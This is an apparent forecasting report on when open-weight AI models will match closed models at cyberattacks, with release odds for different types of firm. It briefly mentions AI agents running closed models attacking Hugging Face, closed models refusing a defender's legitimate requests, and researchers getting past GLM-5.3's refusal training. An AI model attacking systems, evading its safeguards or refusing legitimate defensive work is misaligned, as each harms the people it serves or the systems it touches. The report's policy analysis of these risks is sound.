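Z.ai's GLM-5.3, published at the end of August, went further than either. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete attack programs by itself, as Mythos Preview could. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others without that interest also found a large advance. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to write attack code was more than twice the previous model's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*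 (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in Irregular's tests, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

The newest official result is for Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it did about as well as Anthropic's best model of June 2026 on three new test networks, which are better protected than The Last Ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

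### When an open model could match them

AISI estimated in July that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyberattack capability, a smaller gap than the six to ten months through most of 2025. The Kimi K3.1 Pro result fits the July estimate, since Moonshot published the weights in November, five months after Claude Mythos 5 came out.

We can estimate when open models will reach a given capability level by taking the month when a closed model reached it and adding the usual gap between closed and open models. GPT-6 Astra was on the market by September 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, which breaks into computer systems for less than half the cost, followed in November.

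| Assumed gap | Basis | Open match for GPT-6 Astra | Open match for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Short cyber tasks, July 2026 | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| 5 months | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 | February 2027 | April 2027 |
| 7 months | Simulated networks, July 2026 | April 2027 | June 2027 |
| 8 months | DeepSeek V4-Pro's general ability | May 2027 | July 2027 |
| 10 months | Slowest estimate for 2025 | July 2027 | September 2027 |

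The eight-month figure comes from CAISI, the American institute, which compared general ability rather than hacking, and it probably overstates the current gap in hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older in hacking and one six months older in general ability.

The same arithmetic would have worked earlier in the year. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, so a gap of four to seven months suggested that an open model would match it between August and November. GLM-5.3 arrived at the end of August with similar skills, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a stronger model in November. Open models did repeat the big jump that closed models made in the spring, though AISI had cautioned in July that its estimate could not show whether they would.

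GPT-6 Astra made another big jump. Even if open models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, the gap in ability can still widen. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a gap of four to seven months means the best closed model can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open one can. Progress has since been faster, so the ratio is probably higher.

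Leading firms have begun to slow down for safety, but this will not delay the release of open models that match existing ones. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards and that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. Open developers can use that time to catch up.

The evidence on biology is much thinner. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month gap implies that DeepSeek V4-Pro, published in April 2026, has about the same general ability as the leading models of August 2025, a month after OpenAI's warning about ChatGPT agent. An open model may therefore already be as capable as ChatGPT agent was. But general ability is weak evidence of biological ability, because a developer can leave dangerous biology out of the training data, and AISI similarly warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests. Making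 a pathogen also takes a laboratory and practical skill, whereas hacking takes only a computer. The forecasts below are therefore about cyberattacks.

### Forecasts by type of firm

If a firm had a model that could complete Zero Energy about as reliably as GPT-6 Astra, how likely is it that the firm would publish the weights within 90 days of launch, with that ability largely intact? The percentages on the right are judgements that start from the record of past launches.

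| Type of firm | Examples | From position alone | At the Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader that sells access | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | 14% | 2% |
| Trailing firm that sells something else | Meta, Amazon | 65% | 25% |
| Trailing start-up outside China | Mistral, Reflection | 65% | 40% |
| Chinese start-up under a permit rule | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax | 65% | 50% |

In this record, leaders that sell access have never published a flagship model's weights, and the 14% comes only from a correction for the small number of cases. Their revenue and safety rules both give them reason to keep the weights private.

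Meta and Amazon could afford to publish, since most of their income comes from elsewhere. But that income gives them more to lose from lawsuits and angry governments if someone uses their model in a large attack. Alexandr Wang has already named safety as a reason Meta will not usually open its strongest models. Amazon published Ergo when it was half a year behind, so we can't tell from that what it would do with a Critical model.

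Mistral's customers pay partly for the assurance that nobody can take the model away, so closing its flagship model would weaken its main selling point. Mistral could give those customers private copies instead. European law also requires the company to reduce serious risks before release, which is difficult when users can remove the safeguards.

Chinese start-ups have published their weights most consistently. Since April 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax have published the weights of all six flagships they had made a decision on by November. They are becoming more cautious, though, as MiniMax's handling of M4 and DeepSeek's new policy show. If there is a 70% chance that such a firm wants to publish and a 75% chance that the ministry lets it, the chance of publication is 0.70 × 0.75 = 53%, or about 50%. Alibaba needs the same permit and has just kept Qwen4-Max closed, so 20% is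 a more reasonable estimate for it.

### Why the most willing firm decides

An attacker needs only one developer to publish. If several firms decide independently, the chance that at least one of them releases its weights is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where each p is one firm's chance of publishing. With a modest 20% each, three firms give a 49% chance of at least one release, five firms give 67%, and eight give 83%. The typical firm in this example stays closed, but the public will probably get the weights anyway.

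When firms differ in their willingness to publish weights, the chance that at least one does so depends mostly on the most willing firm. Suppose five cautious firms each have a 10% chance of publishing, a sixth has an 80% chance, and all decide independently. The chance of at least one release is then 88%. Persuading all five cautious firms never to publish lowers it only to 80%, while persuading the sixth to become as cautious as the others lowers it to 47%.

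Even well-intentioned firms can publish a harmful model. Suppose publishing a certain model would do one unit more harm than good on some scale, and each firm honestly estimates the balance with a typical error of one unit. About 16% of firms would wrongly conclude that publishing is beneficial. If five firms judge independently, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84⁵ ≈ 58%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic firm determines the outcome.

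The firms in the table are not fully independent, because one ministry decides for all the Chinese firms. If it allows such releases, and four start-ups each have a 70% chance of making one, the chance of at least one release is 99%. Without permission, none of them can publish legally. With a 75% chance of permission, the overall chance that at least one Chinese start-up makes such a release is 0.75 × 0.99 = 74%. Treating their permits as separate decisions would have given 95%.

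If the ministry refuses, the outcome depends on the other firms. If Mistral, Meta and Amazon all had such a model, a 40% chance of release by Mistral and 25% each by Meta and Amazon would make at least one release 1 − 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 66% likely. These firms are further behind, so half of that, 33%, is a fairer estimate for 2027. The total probability of a release is then 0.74 + 0.25 × 0.33 = 82%.

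A reasonable forecast is an 80% chance that the public will be able to download a model of this ability by the end of 2027, and about a 50% chance by the end of June 2027. The first figure isn't higher because progress could stall, or an incident could stop all firms from releasing weights at once. The June date is somewhat later than the gap alone suggests because firms have started to take longer to release dangerous models.

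### Partial releases near the threshold

Firms have choices between publishing a dangerous model at once and keeping it private, and they have already tried several of them.

The simplest response is to delay releasing the weights. On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the time to test the model with approved security partners. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), thought this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as the reason for delaying weights.

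The two weeks probably achieved little. Z.ai added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, but these do not come with the weights. It also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The long gap between the releases of closed and open models helped defenders far more. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found over 10,000 flaws in critical software in the months before GLM-5.3 came out.

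A firm can also try to remove the dangerous ability, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model still matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's cyberattack tests. It might have been stronger without the cuts, but the result suggests that removing hacking material from training does not remove hacking ability from a model that programs very well. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by giving Kimi K3 much more of the later trial-and-error training, instead of building a new model. Anyone with enough computing power could do something similar with the public weights of either model, and could include the hacking material that Moonshot left out.

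Releasing the weights of smaller versions is the most commercially attractive compromise, and Alibaba has promised to do this for Qwen4. It is less reliable as a safety measure, because a smaller model can still be more dangerous. GLM-5.3 has only 320 billion weights, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, yet it was better at hacking. China's draft rules would not cover it based on size, though they might still cover it because of its rank or its ability to find flaws.

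Finally, a firm can offer the strongest version only to approved users. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and MiniMax plans to restrict some of M4's abilities in a similar way. This works well when the weights stay on the firm's computers. Giving approved users the weights is riskier. Meta did this with the first Llama in 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week.

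Near the threshold, a Chinese start-up would most likely combine these measures by selling the full model through its API, testing for one to three months, and then publishing a version with weaker hacking skills. Outside testers would have to check whether that version still counts as a Critical model, and Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that it often would.

### Why the forecast could be wrong

The forecasts by type of firm assume that a developer knows how dangerous its model is when it decides whether to publish the weights, but often it may not. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, and the results from Irregular and Japan came in late October, all after the weights were public. AISI's result for Kimi K3.1 Pro came five weeks after the release. AISI says its tests probably understate what open models can do, because it did not adapt them to get the best performance. A firm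 that misses the danger will behave as it did with earlier models, so its chance of publishing is closer to 65% than to 50%.

Testing a model before its weights are released does not always change the decision to release them. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, after the model had completed The Last Ones once, and Moonshot released the weights four days later. The institutes had found the model well behind the leading models, so Moonshot could fairly be reassured by the result. Nobody has yet seen how a firm responds to an official finding that its unreleased model matches the best closed models.

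A serious incident would push the forecast the other way. If attackers used an open model to shut down hospitals or a power grid, governments could act within days. China could stop granting licences automatically, and the United States could order hosting sites to remove the model. Developers might stop releasing weights without being told to. The calculation above would no longer hold, because one event would lower every firm's chance of releasing weights at the same time. The effect might not last, and its direction would depend on the cause. Agents running OpenAI's closed models attacked Hugging Face in July, and governments did not restrict open models in response.

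That attack is also the best argument that releasing capable open models can make people safer. Hugging Face turned to GLM because leading closed models refused its requests, presumably because a defender's questions about an attack look much like an attacker's. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders too. Registration would solve part of the problem, but a small company under attack may not have registered, and foreign defenders can lose access overnight, as the American order of June 2026 showed.

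This argument is strong for models that attackers already have. It is weaker for the first open model at a new level of capability, because copying a model takes minutes, while repairing the software it can break into takes much longer. Defenders would gain most if they received such a model some months before everyone else. The argument matters for the forecast whether or not it is right, because it gives firms that want to release their weights a respectable reason to do so.

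### Signs to watch

The dates below are based on the arithmetic and on announcements by firms and governments. The last column shows how each event should change the 80% forecast for the end of 2027.

| When | Event | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| By early March 2027 | MiniMax keeps M4's weights private although its outside evaluation finds no serious problem | 75% |
| January to June 2027 | An open model completes Zero Energy in an AISI test | The forecast has come true |
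| End of July 2027 | No open model has completed it, ten months after GPT-6 Astra | 55% |
| No date set | China's final export catalogue keeps automatic licences for open releases | 85% |
| No date set | China refuses a licence for a leading open model on security grounds | 45% |
| No date set | DeepSeek publishes a model above its lowest tier | 85% |
| Any time | Investigators trace a major attack to an open model | 50% |

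If MiniMax publishes M4, the forecast would barely change, because the company has promised to do so. The findings of the outside evaluation would be more useful. If the evaluators report that M4 can attack well-defended networks and MiniMax publishes it anyway, the 50% forecast for Chinese start-ups is too low.

China could issue its final catalogue at any time. The catalogue's wording on models that find software flaws matters more than its limits on size, because a broad definition would let officials require an ordinary licence for almost any strong programming model.

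DeepSeek's next flagship model will be the first real test of its December policy. According to ChinaTechNews, the policy refers to danger levels from a framework that Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published, so outsiders can compare DeepSeek's reasoning with a public standard. If DeepSeek sells a model that matches the best closed models at hacking but keeps the weights private because of that ability, it will be the first time that one of the most consistent open developers has withheld a flagship's weights for safety.
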